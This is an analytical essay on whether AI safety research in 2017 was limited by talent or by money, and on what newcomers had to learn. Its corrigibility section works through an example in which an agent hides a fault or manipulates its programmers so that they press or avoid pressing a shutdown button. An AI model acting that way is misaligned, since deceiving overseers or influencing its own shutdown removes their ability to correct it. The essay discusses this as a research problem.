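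The money also has to last. The US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, then held it roughly flat. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the surge and the slowdown after it caused substantial problems in the market for researchers, and did not fix the features of scientific careers that put young people off. It recommended smooth growth, with bridge funding when budgets change suddenly. AI safety faced a similar risk on a small scale. The main academic grants were due to end in 2018, well before a student who began a doctorate in 2017 would finish, and Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff".

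### Why employers did not simply raise salaries

In an essay on "talent-constrained" organisations, Vipul Naik raised the possibility that employers who complain of a talent shortage are paying too little. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* summarises his essay but adds that there are considerations on the other side.

In *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations what they might do if they tried to spend more on attracting talent, and whether they would raise salaries. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many early AI safety organisations had close ties to it.

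One leader guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10%, because pay would be the deciding factor for one candidate in ten. Existing staff might also become 5 to 10% more productive. Suppose an organisation has 20 staff on $80,000 and plans to hire five more. Raising all 25 salaries by half would cost $1 million a year and bring in, on average, half an extra person. The higher productivity of existing staff would be worth another one or two people. The organisation would therefore pay $1 million a year for the work of 1.5 to 2.5 extra people, most of it done by existing staff, when each extra person would have cost $80,000 at the old salary.

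Other leaders cited their host institutions' limits on pay, resentment among existing staff if only newcomers were paid more, and how high salaries would look to donors. One thought money would not sway the best candidates because they were also the most altruistic. Another said that qualified people "just don't really exist". Several did want to spend more, on recruiters, training programmes with proper salaries, or endowed chairs and fellowships. One leader rejected the premise, thinking that enough people could eventually do the work and that the real difficulty was learning to trust people and training them.

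Todd had given a related reason in a footnote to the 2015 article. If a donor pays ordinary computer scientists to study the dangers of advanced AI, and they do not care about those dangers, the donor cannot easily tell from month to month whether they are making progress. The questions are vague, and the researchers may not be able to guess which lines of work matter most to the donor. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the researchers and the donor want different things and the donor cannot properly check the researchers' work. Todd concluded that in practice only people who cared deeply about the subject were worth hiring, however talented the others were.

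This would explain how a field could be short of people while universities had plenty of computer scientists. The argument was weaker in 2017 than in 2015, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had since restated several of the questions as machine learning experiments, which a specialist can judge without knowing why the researcher did them. The difficulty remained for MIRI's kind of work, where few outsiders could tell a good result from a bad one.

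### What organisations said a hire was worth

Todd had suggested measuring the shortage by asking leaders how they would trade donations against new staff. 80,000 Hours began to survey organisations in the movement in August 2016, with 16 of them, and reported the results in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). The later surveys put dollar prices on staff. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) compares the answers for the two years:

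| Compensation wanted for losing a recent hire for three years | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each question. 80,000 Hours described the results for the two years as very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. The question's wording had also changed. In 2017 leaders had to imagine that they could not have hired the person until three years later, and in 2018 that the person had to stop working for three years. Losing a colleague in the middle of projects is probably worse than hiring the same colleague late.

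In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ranged from $350,000 to $8.2 million. The median is about eight times Farquhar's estimate of the annual cost of a company researcher.

These answers are weak evidence about AI safety in particular, because most of the people who put a monetary value on a safety researcher had probably never tried to hire one. Of the 37 participants in the 2018 survey, only one each came from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Others worked on animal welfare, global poverty or the movement itself.

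80,000 Hours had little confidence in the values that leaders placed on their recent hires. Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on these figures, and those who had read the 2017 results may have used them as a starting point. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours offered four explanations for the high figures. The leaders might be wrong, a good hire might be much better than the next candidate, the organisations might find it easy to raise money, or they might want to avoid another round of hiring.

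The second explanation relies on a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that each new employee takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. Candidate A would produce work worth $150,000 a year, B $110,000 and C $100,000. After subtracting the cost of management time, A is worth $50,000, B $10,000 and C nothing. A produces only 36% more than B but is worth five times as much to the organisation. The organisation could therefore be willing to pay a lot for A even if many people like B and C were available.

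Easy fundraising is harder to interpret. An organisation that can easily raise money has little use for an extra million dollars, so it will ask for a large sum in exchange for a colleague. That price reflects how little the organisation values money more than it reflects the quality of its staff. 80,000 Hours regarded this as a flaw, because a donor could give to somebody who needed the money more. But the low value of money is relevant to the narrower question of whether a lack of money or a lack of people held an organisation back.

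The most serious problem is that the question was about people whom employers had already hired, tested, trained and come to trust. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, a 2018 forum post, 80,000 Hours explained why the same employers might not hurry to hire anyone else. Recruiting takes senior staff's time, a small team can absorb only a few newcomers a year, and one bad appointment can undo the work of several good ones. If a search takes a month of a senior person's time, and the organisation values that month at $100,000, anyone already through the process is worth $100,000 more to it than an equally able stranger.

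A commenter who had recruited elsewhere replied that this made the prices nearly useless to job seekers. Whatever makes hiring costly also makes the next employee worth less than the last one. If managers already divide their time sensibly between hiring and other work, one more hire may add almost nothing once the managers' time is taken into account. Critics in the same discussion thought that the organisations had enough applicants but lacked the capacity to take them on.

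A probably more informative question in the 2017 survey by 80,000 Hours asked how much more good each organisation could do over the next three years with twice the funding, and how much more with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. The 18 answers averaged 36% for funding and 48% for applicants. In the same year, leaders rated themselves 2.6 for talent constraint and 1.1 for funding constraint on a scale from 0 to 4. By both measures, a shortage of people limited organisations more than a shortage of money, but more money would have helped too, and the gap between 36% and 48% is much smaller than a price of a million dollars suggests.

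### How to tell which constraint was binding

A more reliable test would be to see what happens when a donor gives an employer enough money for one more salary. If the employer soon fills the post at the usual wage with someone it would otherwise have turned away, it was short of funding. If the post stays empty for a year, or the employer fills it only by outbidding another safety group, the field was short of people. A count of suitable applicants, vacancies and unspent grants at each employer would have settled much of the argument in 2017, but nobody published one. The results can also differ between employers. MIRI could still have used more money in 2017, while a company laboratory with rich backers had little need of donations.

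Alfrink admitted that the 2015 paragraph might be out of date. Technical spending had doubled between 2015 and 2016, so a claim that donors had nobody to fund could easily have stopped being true. An 80,000 Hours survey in August 2017, two months after Alfrink's announcement, suggests that the general picture had not changed. The survey is much weaker evidence for the part about AI safety, which in 2017 was still supported mainly by Todd's contacts with funders.

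Some funders also held back because they doubted that the research was tractable, meaning that anybody could make real progress on it. 80,000 Hours recognised a class of problems on which neither more money nor more people would achieve much, and these funders may have thought AI safety was one of them. Todd replied that somebody first had to show that progress was possible, and that earlier attempts to do so had brought large increases in funding. If Todd was right, a convincing result was valuable partly because it would persuade donors to pay for more researchers. But it also means that some of the money would become available only after the research had succeeded.

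A simpler objection is that there was competition for doctoral places, which the reader who questioned Alfrink had heard about. A shortage of funding would produce such competition, but so could a shortage of professors to supervise the students, in which case stipends alone would not have created many places.

Todd's article contains a possible answer in its discussion of science in general. Todd accepted that many researchers fail to get academic posts for lack of funding, and that more money would therefore produce more research. He still called science talent-constrained, because the best researchers usually do get posts and achieve far more than the typical one. If the same holds for AI safety, the field could turn good applicants away and still be short of talent, as long as the people it lacked were much better than those it turned away. This makes the claim hard to refute with evidence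 about applicants. It depends on how much better the best researchers are, which Todd did not measure for AI safety.

Judging by the 2017 evidence, there was probably a real shortage of researchers who could already choose their own problems and work without much guidance. More money could raise their pay or move them between employers, but it could not produce many more of them within a year or two. The evidence for a shortage of capable students is much weaker, and funded places with somebody to teach them might well have brought more of them into the field.

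## What a newcomer had to learn

How quickly a capable student could become a useful researcher depended on what they had to learn. Suppose a mathematics graduate decided in 2017 to work on corrigibility, MIRI's problem of designing a system that accepts correction. The graduate would have had to learn some background subjects, read the original papers, find an open problem, and then produce work that somebody would pay for. Alfrink's team later chose corrigibility for the first unit of their course.

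### The background subjects

Alfrink's project, Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE), listed five technical prerequisites on its LessWrong wiki page: probability, decision and game theory, computability, logic and linear algebra. Some safety research also needed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of these subjects have a clear use in work on corrigibility:

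| Subject | What it covers | Use in work on corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Reasoning about uncertain events | Calculating what an agent expects when its makers may or may not correct it |
| Decision and game theory | Choices, including those that depend on what others do | Checking whether an agent gains by misleading its makers |
| Computability | What a program can and cannot calculate | Studying agents that are themselves programs |
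| Logic | What follows from a set of statements | Studying agents that reason about new versions of themselves |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning from rewards | Studying systems that people interrupt while they learn |

A mathematics graduate would usually know linear algebra and probability already, and could learn most of the rest from undergraduate textbooks. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Nate Soares recommended 18 chapters on set theory, four on computability and logic, and five on probability, but told readers to skip whatever they already knew. The reading would probably have taken someone used to proofs a few months.

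However, the graduate had no agreed reading list. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety syllabus* (2016) was also meant for mathematics and computer science students, but its machine learning reading included two general textbooks, Bishop's and Murphy's, and parts of others on Bayesian statistics and information theory. In the comments on *MIRI research guide*, Soares explained that MIRI's list included only what its active research directly required. He considered knowledge of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, useful but not really necessary. A graduate could therefore spend months on logic or on machine learning, depending on which list they found first.

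It was also hard to know how much background study was enough. One reader of the RAISE team's announcement, *Soon a weekly AI safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* (2018), thought an undergraduate mathematics degree might be enough for MIRI's topics. A reader of a later post, *AI safety prerequisites course*, doubted that material from the first two years of a computer science degree was enough. They could both be right, but neither gave learners a way to check whether they were ready. Learners risked studying textbooks without ever reaching the research, or starting the research too early to understand it. It is unknown how many people gave up at this stage.

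### Reading the original papers

Soares wrote that corrigibility was so new that "a paper or two" would bring a reader up to date. The main paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and does not deceive them. The agent should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and ensure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

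Soares and colleagues reduced this to a small problem about a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button and pursue its ordinary goal if they don't. An obvious approach is to reward it for shutting down in the first case and for ordinary work in the second, but it is hard to decide how large the reward for shutting down should be.

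An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance the programmers will press the button. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by hiding a fault or raise it to 90% by misbehaving on purpose, but either trick reduces the value of its work to 9. If *c* is the reward for shutting down, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* for honest work, 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* for hiding the fault, and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* for misbehaving.

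| Reward for shutting down | Honest work | Hiding the fault | Misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by stopping people from pressing the button if the reward is too low, and by alarming its programmers into pressing it if the reward is too high. In this example, honest work is the best option only when the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures occur in general, and suggested setting the reward equal to the most the agent could have earned by working.

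But an agent that is indifferent to the button also has little reason to keep it working, or to put one in any agent it builds. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a solution. No proposal they examined was known to satisfy all five, and they described the problem as "wide-open".

The graduate could follow this part of the paper after a first course in probability. The requirement about new agents leads to much harder reading on how a system can reason about a more intelligent successor. Soares recommended four papers on that topic and mentioned several further technical reports, but warned that most of the reports did not explain their motivations well. He had also written walkthroughs of two papers to make them easier to read.

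### Research debt

Olah and Carter described this problem in general terms in *Research Debt* (2017), which was published three months before Alfrink's announcement and which Alfrink linked to. They write that an author can either work hard to make an idea clear or do little and leave the work to readers, and that research debt builds up when authors leave it to readers.

In a group of *N* researchers who all want to understand one another, each spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's. The time per person is

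*a* + *b*(*N* − 1).

Suppose that if a researcher spends 20 hours explaining their work, each reader needs 10 hours to understand it, and if the researcher spends 60 hours, each reader needs only 4. In a group of ten where everyone explains their own work and reads everyone else's, the better explanations only reduce each person's total from 110 hours to 96. In a group of 50, they reduce it from 510 hours to 256. A newcomer who wants to understand the work of all 50 researchers saves 300 hours.

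When understanding everyone's work takes too much effort, researchers specialise and the field fragments. This complicates the 2017 diagnosis, because specialisation may itself be partly a result of poor explanation. But poor explanation probably accounts for only a little of the division in AI safety, since a field of 50 to 100 people was small enough for a determined reader to follow a large part of it. The gap between logic and machine learning arose mainly because researchers had chosen different methods.

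Better teaching could remove only part of the difficulty of learning the field, as the shutdown problem shows. On Arbital, a website of explanations that many AI safety researchers used, *Utility indifference* states a central part of the problem as three requirements. The agent must want to keep the button and the behaviour attached to it, must not try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and must not try to cause anyone to press it. Most people can understand these requirements in a minute, yet Arbital still described the problem as open and harder than it sounded. The requirements conflict with each other, and a better explanation would not change that. Newcomers also faced research debt, which included notation and motivation left unexplained and the need to search old forum posts for approaches that had already failed. A good textbook could remove most of this debt.

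In a young field, discovering ideas and explaining them are not always easy to separate. Olah and Carter point out that people who cannot explain an idea well often do not fully understand it. A better explanation may require a new notation or a different way of stating the problem, and finding one can take as much skill as the original discovery. They therefore thought that researchers could not leave explanation to less skilled writers, and that one person writing a textbook could not do it all.

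Reducing research debt in AI safety would therefore take time from researchers who were already scarce, and they had little reason to do it. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours in total. Saving one second for each reader of a paper with 100 readers would save less than two minutes. Most people who would have benefited from clearer papers on corrigibility were not yet in the field, and researchers got little credit for writing for them. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem across machine learning, where new methods appeared quickly and there were no authoritative sources.

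### Finding a problem and a salary

After reading the papers, the graduate needed something new to work on. Soares described two usual ways to join MIRI's research team. One was to attend a workshop, but places were limited and workshops could be far apart. The other was to read MIRI's online research forum, find an open problem, solve it and post the result. Soares admitted that forum posts could be "quite opaque", because they were unfinished results written for researchers who already knew the background.

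Many first ideas about corrigibility were already known to fail. A newcomer might suggest penalising the agent for deception, but Soares and colleagues had argued that this would give the agent a reason to search for ways to mislead people that did not meet the programmers' definition of deception. They also argued that making an agent uncertain about its goal would not be enough. If the programmers had made a mistake in how the agent would learn the right goal, it could still resist their attempts to correct it.

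A commenter on the 2018 RAISE announcement thought choosing the right question was the hard part, both in MIRI's kind of work and in machine learning. There were plenty of resources on logic and deep learning, but no good ones on using either to answer important safety questions. The commenter also thought graduate school was more useful for learning to do research than for any particular background knowledge. If so, the textbooks were the easier part of the training, and graduates most lacked practice under an experienced researcher.

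Even a correct result might not lead to a job, because MIRI was small and short of money. A graduate could spend a year solving a small part of a problem and only then learn that MIRI had no job to offer or considered the work too weak.

### A small field divided further

Knowing logic did not qualify the graduate for most other jobs in the field. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, an essay from June 2018, calls machine learning and the abstract reasoning about intelligence and existential risk done at places like MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute "two wildly different fields". Employers of engineers also wanted different skills from one another. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), knowledge of reinforcement learning was particularly useful at OpenAI, while the research organisation Ought looked for people interested in functional programming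 and compilers. One of DeepMind's teams worked on proving properties of neural networks.

A small, specialised field has few openings for any one specialist. Suppose a field of 50 people grows by 30% in a year and another 10% of its posts become vacant. Employers then have 20 posts to fill. If a third of these are in mathematical theory, a logician can apply for about seven, and only some of those will involve corrigibility. In a field of 100 people, the logician could apply for 13 or 14.

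Suppose that 20 people finish their training that year, ten in logic and ten in machine learning. Three logicians find no job, and three machine learning posts stay empty. The field has as many trained people as posts, but employers could truthfully report a shortage of talent and applicants a shortage of jobs. A larger field would have the same problem in proportion to its size, but each specialist would have more employers to try.

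By March 2019 MIRI was inviting software engineers to apply without prior familiarity with its research. That made MIRI more accessible to programmers, but did not help a logician who wanted to join a machine learning team. Switching would have required further study, and the amount would have depended on how far apart the two subjects were.

### Who could take the risk

Learners did all of this preparation at their own expense, with no salary, no recognised certificate at the end, and no early sign of whether they would be good enough. In Alfrink's view, only people who were unusually willing to take risks or had "a perfect safety net" could commit themselves fully.

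Suppose that the graduate could earn $60,000 a year elsewhere, studies full time for two years, and has a one in four chance of getting a research post. On average, four people would have to try for each new researcher, at a total cost of $480,000 in lost wages. Three of the four would give up $120,000 each and get little in return. A donor's grant to MIRI or a higher salary for its staff would not have reduced this cost, although a higher salary would have made the chance of a post more attractive.

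The risk would have deterred people with children, debts or no savings, and probably also able people who doubted themselves. Those who went ahead were not necessarily the best researchers. If ability is unrelated to willingness to take the risk, and only one in five suitable people will take it, the field loses four-fifths of its potential recruits before any employer assesses them.

The risk was much smaller in machine learning. A doctoral student received a stipend and a recognised degree, and could find other work if a safety career failed. An engineer could study for a few hours a week while keeping a job. Another reader of the RAISE announcement noted that MIRI's subject had no equally clear academic route. By late 2018, 80,000 Hours was also telling engineers who needed to leave their jobs to study that they could apply for a grant.

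### Evidence that entry could be quick

Some areas required much less preparation than Alfrink described. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (July 2017), Amodei argued that the most valuable safety research was also useful for present problems, and that people could work on it like any other area of machine learning. On that view, someone already trained in machine learning had little extra to learn.

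Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Google Brain, wrote the 2018 guide to machine learning engineering for 80,000 Hours. Some engineering posts on safety teams required strong programming and a technical degree or similar experience, but no experience of machine learning. For the other posts, Olsson expected an engineer with basic knowledge to need at least 200 hours of focused practice in writing and debugging learning algorithms. The engineer did not need to read all the latest papers, do original research, or work on safety at this stage.

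In 2018, Daniel Ziegler, already a strong programmer who knew the basics of machine learning, studied full-time for about six weeks. He read 20 to 30 papers with a housemate and reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, then got a job on OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours contrasted this with a doctorate, which might have taken him six years.

Ziegler's case shows that a lack of specialised knowledge did not have to keep a good engineer out for years. But he had advantages that Alfrink's learners usually lacked. Before he started, he asked Amodei, who led the team he wanted to join, what to study. He also had someone to study with, and he was applying for an engineering post where others had already chosen the research direction. His success does not show how many people prepared in the same way and were turned down.

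80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide written partly in 2023 and still online in 2026, reports that "exceptionally talented people" have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields, "sometimes in less than a year". It says other readers may need several years of preparation. These cases show that not everyone needed long, specialised training, but they are weak evidence about the typical newcomer.

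### What the guides require now

Most technical safety research now involves experiments on existing AI systems, particularly language models, so newcomers need different preparation. 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply for supporting roles in experimental research straight away, even without a background in machine learning. It considers mathematics much less important than programming and practical machine learning. It had already added a note to Olsson's guide in February 2022 saying that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the original text implied.

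The guide includes two employers' rough tests. DeepMind's safety team would probably interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Either employer may have changed its test since then. A learner can attempt such a task at home and see whether the result works, but in 2017 there was no such way to check a new idea about corrigibility. The skills are also worth money outside AI safety, so a learner who doesn't find work in the field loses less.

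Preparing to lead a research project still takes much longer. Most research leads have a doctorate, which takes four to six years. According to 80,000 Hours, an applicant to one of the top 20 machine learning programmes would probably need a workshop paper as first author and a major conference paper as third author. Producing these papers may take a year or two as a research assistant, and those posts are competitive too.

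Explanations have improved, but *Superintelligence risk education that scales*, which promotes a course called Lens Academy, argues that most introductions cover many topics in little depth and leave people unable to explain why alignment is difficult. *Reflections on Lens Academy AI risk fundamentals*, a participant's account of the course, describes six weeks of reading with an AI tutor. Such a tutor could remove some research debt by answering questions whenever a reader gets stuck, though one satisfied participant is little evidence of how much people learn.

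The move to experiments on language models therefore made it easier for engineers to enter the field, mostly because they needed less specialised knowledge. It did not make them easy to hire. 80,000 Hours still describes the jobs as very competitive, partly because there are too few managers. Theoretical work is hardly any easier to enter than before. *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course* calls for mathematics at the level of a university major, though not the degree itself. There are also fewer theoretical posts than experimental ones. A graduate who wanted to solve the shutdown problem theoretically would still need most of the 2017 reading list, and could no longer do so at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

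## What other sciences show about the cost of changing field

Alfrink and 80,000 Hours argued mostly from cases they knew. Researchers have measured similar drawbacks of changing field in other sciences, using data on patents, health research grants, publications and applications for doctoral places. Most of these data come from large, established fields, but AI safety in 2017 was neither large nor established.

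### Why older fields demand more specialisation

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, gave an economic explanation for why specialisation grows. As a science accumulates discoveries, newcomers have more to learn. They can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower part of the subject and rely on colleagues who know the rest.

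Jones looked for both responses in 2.9 million US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. The data include inventors' names for patents since 1975, and Jones found birth dates for about 55,000 of them on a public website. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The probability that an inventor working alone would change technical field from one patent to the next fell by about 6% per decade. The age figures are the least reliable, because the inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample.

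To compare fields, Jones traced the patents that each patent cited, then the patents those cited, and so on. A large tree of citations suggests that an invention rests on a lot of earlier knowledge. Inventors in fields with larger trees worked in larger teams and changed field less often, as one would expect, but they did not start later. In 31 of 36 technical categories, inventors tended to get their first patent at 29, and the average age was nearly the same for furniture as for nuclear technology.

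Jones explained this with a model in which the knowledge behind each area of work forms a circle with a circumference of 1. A newcomer chooses how much of the circle to learn, the breadth *b*. The depth *D* is the amount of knowledge in the area. The cost of the newcomer's education is

(*b* × *D*)<sup>*ε*</sup>,

where *ε* is a positive number that sets how quickly the cost rises with the amount learned. Broader knowledge leads to more ideas but costs more. People can choose any area, so they move towards the ones with better returns until the returns are equal. Jones showed that everyone in the same generation then chooses the same total amount of education, *b* × *D*, and that people in deeper areas learn a smaller part of the circle.

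If everyone is willing to study for six years, one person can learn everything in an area with six years of material. In an area with 24 years of material, each person learns a quarter of it, so a project needs a team of four.

The model also covers the choice between areas. Researchers in a crowded specialty duplicate one another's work, so each earns less. The ratio of researchers in areas 1 and 2 is

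*L*₁/*L*₂ = [(*A*₁/*A*₂) × (*D*₂/*D*₁)<sup>*β*</sup>]<sup>1/*σ*</sup>,

where *A* is the number of opportunities in an area, *β* is how much broad knowledge helps and *σ* is how much crowding hurts. If two areas have equal opportunities, *β* and *σ* are both 0.5, and one area has a quarter of the other's depth, it attracts four times as many researchers. An area with nobody in it becomes "too tempting to ignore".

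By this reasoning, a new field with important open problems should have attracted enough researchers without help, but Alfrink described the opposite. In the model, people can borrow against their future income to pay for training and can patent good ideas and sell the rights, whereas someone who spent two years studying corrigibility could do neither.

It is also unclear how deep AI safety was. Its own literature was small, but Jones counts the foundations of a field as part of its depth. Aircraft design, for example, builds on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. AI safety built on logic or machine learning, both much older fields, so a newcomer trained in neither had a lot to learn.

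### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

The inventors in Jones's model choose an area once, at the start of their careers. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what it takes to get scientists who already have a subject to change it, using evidence from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also runs targeted competitions for research on narrow topics it chooses, such as brain tumours in children. Each of these competitions offered roughly $2–3 million.

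Myers compared the scientists who entered each competition with those who could have entered but did not. The comparison covered about 140,000 potential applicants and 20 million pairs of a scientist and a competition. The scientist entered the competition in about one of every 1,800 pairs.

The distance between topics came from a comparison of texts. A program that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles scored the similarity between the call for applications and each scientist's earlier publications. As Myers explains in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, the score for two documents *a* and *b* is a sum over all the topics *j* that they might share:

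similarity = Σ (*λ*<sub>*j,a*</sub> × *λ*<sub>*j,b*</sub>) / *f*<sub>*j*</sub>.

Here *λ* depends on how often the topic occurs in a document, and *f* is how common it is in the literature as a whole. Dividing by *f* gives rare topics more weight. A shared topic found in one article in 10,000 adds 1,000 times as much to the score as an equally prominent one found in one article in ten.

According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), competitions offering larger sums attracted more applicants, but similarity to a scientist's earlier work had a much larger effect. A competition in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of one at the 80th percentile.

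Myers used these two effects to estimate how much extra funding would make up for a competition being further from a scientist's own work. If scientists are equally likely to enter a close competition that offers them $1 million on average and a more distant one that offers $3 million, the extra distance costs them the equivalent of $2 million in grants. In the data, it took a fourfold increase in expected funding to offset a drop of one standard deviation in similarity. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

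One standard deviation is a small change. The appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a project one standard deviation closer to the Zika work would be a trial of a dengue vaccine. Both would use rhesus monkeys again. The scientist would want about four times as much funding to choose the monkey virus project over the dengue trial.

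In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, an article for a general audience, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change topic by 30%, which was more than any common type of NIH grant provided. Scientists who change topic may have to replace pieces of laboratory equipment that cost over $100,000 each, some of their knowledge becomes less useful, and they may prefer their old subject.

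The $4 million is research funding, not personal pay, and the NIH gets research in return. *The Elasticity of Science* found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. The estimate may also overstate the cost of changing field, because NIH staff often used these competitions to fill gaps in what they funded. If scientists had avoided a topic because it was unpromising, part of the money compensated them for that rather than for moving away from their earlier work.

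Myers also tested whether the changes lasted by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their publications were closer to the target topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers knew of no grant from a major funder just to let a laboratory change its focus. By late 2018, AI safety had something similar on a small scale, with grants for engineers who needed to leave their jobs to study.

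### What happens to people who change field

A donor who pays for a change of field also needs to know whether the newcomer will do good work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents were from their authors' earlier work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had.

This could be misleading if researchers whose work is going badly are more likely to try something else. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events that pushed researchers out of a subject or drew them into a new one, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a large penalty. The pandemic is an imperfect test because scientists could choose whether to work on the virus, but it is unlikely that everyone who did so had been doing badly in their earlier work.

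Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) note in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* that Hill and colleagues' results support one explanation: established researchers have expertise, reputations and contacts that are worth less in a new field. Students have much less to lose, so Xiang and colleagues examined all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. They compared the subject of each applicant's previous degree with that of the doctorate, and used the text of about ten million abstracts to measure the distance between the two.

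About 38.5% of applicants changed subject, and those who moved further had slightly lower undergraduate grades. After adjusting for grades, test scores, research experience and other differences, Xiang and colleagues found that an average change of subject reduced the chance of admission from 15% to about 14.2%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have had the same effect.

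Once enrolled, the average student who had changed subject was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time. For a doctorate of five or six years, this probably means a delay of months rather than years. These students published about as much as others and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to be among the most cited fifth of their year, so there is no sign that the university was missing out on exceptional outsiders. The comparison may understate the disadvantage of changing subject, because if admissions committees expected more of outsiders, the ones they accepted were probably stronger in ways that the data did not record.

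Students therefore seem to lose fairly little by changing field, at least if they join an established department with courses and supervisors. The results for established researchers are much worse.

### Why a young field may be different

Young fields have less of their own literature to master and few established experts to compete with. The Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022) summarises a study that followed fields from their creation to their decline. Small interdisciplinary teams of early-career researchers published disruptive work in the early stages, while large, specialised teams were typical of the late stages. This fits Jones's model well, although such a study could easily miss fields that never attracted enough people to grow.

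Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works, similarly argues from experience that people who enter a field early can work on fundamental questions, often without much background, and need to worry less about others publishing the same result first. He suspects that fields in which doctoral students do much of the best work are especially likely to flourish.

But young fields also lack things that established ones provide, such as standard textbooks and reading lists, which AI safety did not have in 2017. New Things Under the Sun's *Steering Science with Prizes*, an episode of a podcast about innovation research, explains that researchers also need colleagues who will review their papers with an open mind and cite them. Entering a field with few such colleagues is risky, and if everyone waits for others to go first, the field stays small.

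This affected the two halves of AI safety differently. Anyone who worked on the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could send the results to machine learning conferences, which already had referees, while a mathematician with a new result on logical uncertainty had far fewer people to send it to.

A public sign of approval, such as a prize, can help people enter a field at the same time. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied prizes in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. According to an opinion article on this research from the American Physical Society (2021), topics linked to a prize later grew about 40% faster than expected from their previous ten years, both in the number of participants and in new arrivals. The prizes may not have caused all of this, because prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow anyway. Still, the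 result gives some support to Alfrink's other explanation, that few students took up AI safety because they had never come across it.

### Predictions for a field of under 100 people

The four main studies lead to rather different predictions for AI safety in 2017:

| Study | Prediction | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Newcomers arrive quickly, because there are few rivals and little to learn | The model assumes that people can borrow for training and sell their ideas |
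| Myers | Established scientists come only for large grants, and drift back after a few years | Biomedical research needs more specialised equipment |
| Hill and colleagues | People from distant subjects do less influential work than they did before | A small field gives nobody many citations |
| Xiang and colleagues | Students can enter at a small cost and take slightly longer to qualify | The students joined established departments |

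Jones's prediction seems to fit the years after 2017 better than 2017 itself. The field has since grown quickly, but mostly at organisations founded after 2017. Many people joined once somebody offered them salaries, which suggests that learning a new field was not the only barrier.

Myers's estimates of the money needed to move scientists were clearly too high for AI safety. Farquhar estimated that all technical safety research at universities in 2016 cost $1.22 million, which is less than a third of what it would take to move a single biomedical scientist by 30%, yet it paid for work at many universities. Computer scientists rarely needed new laboratories, and many of them probably proposed projects close to what they were already doing.

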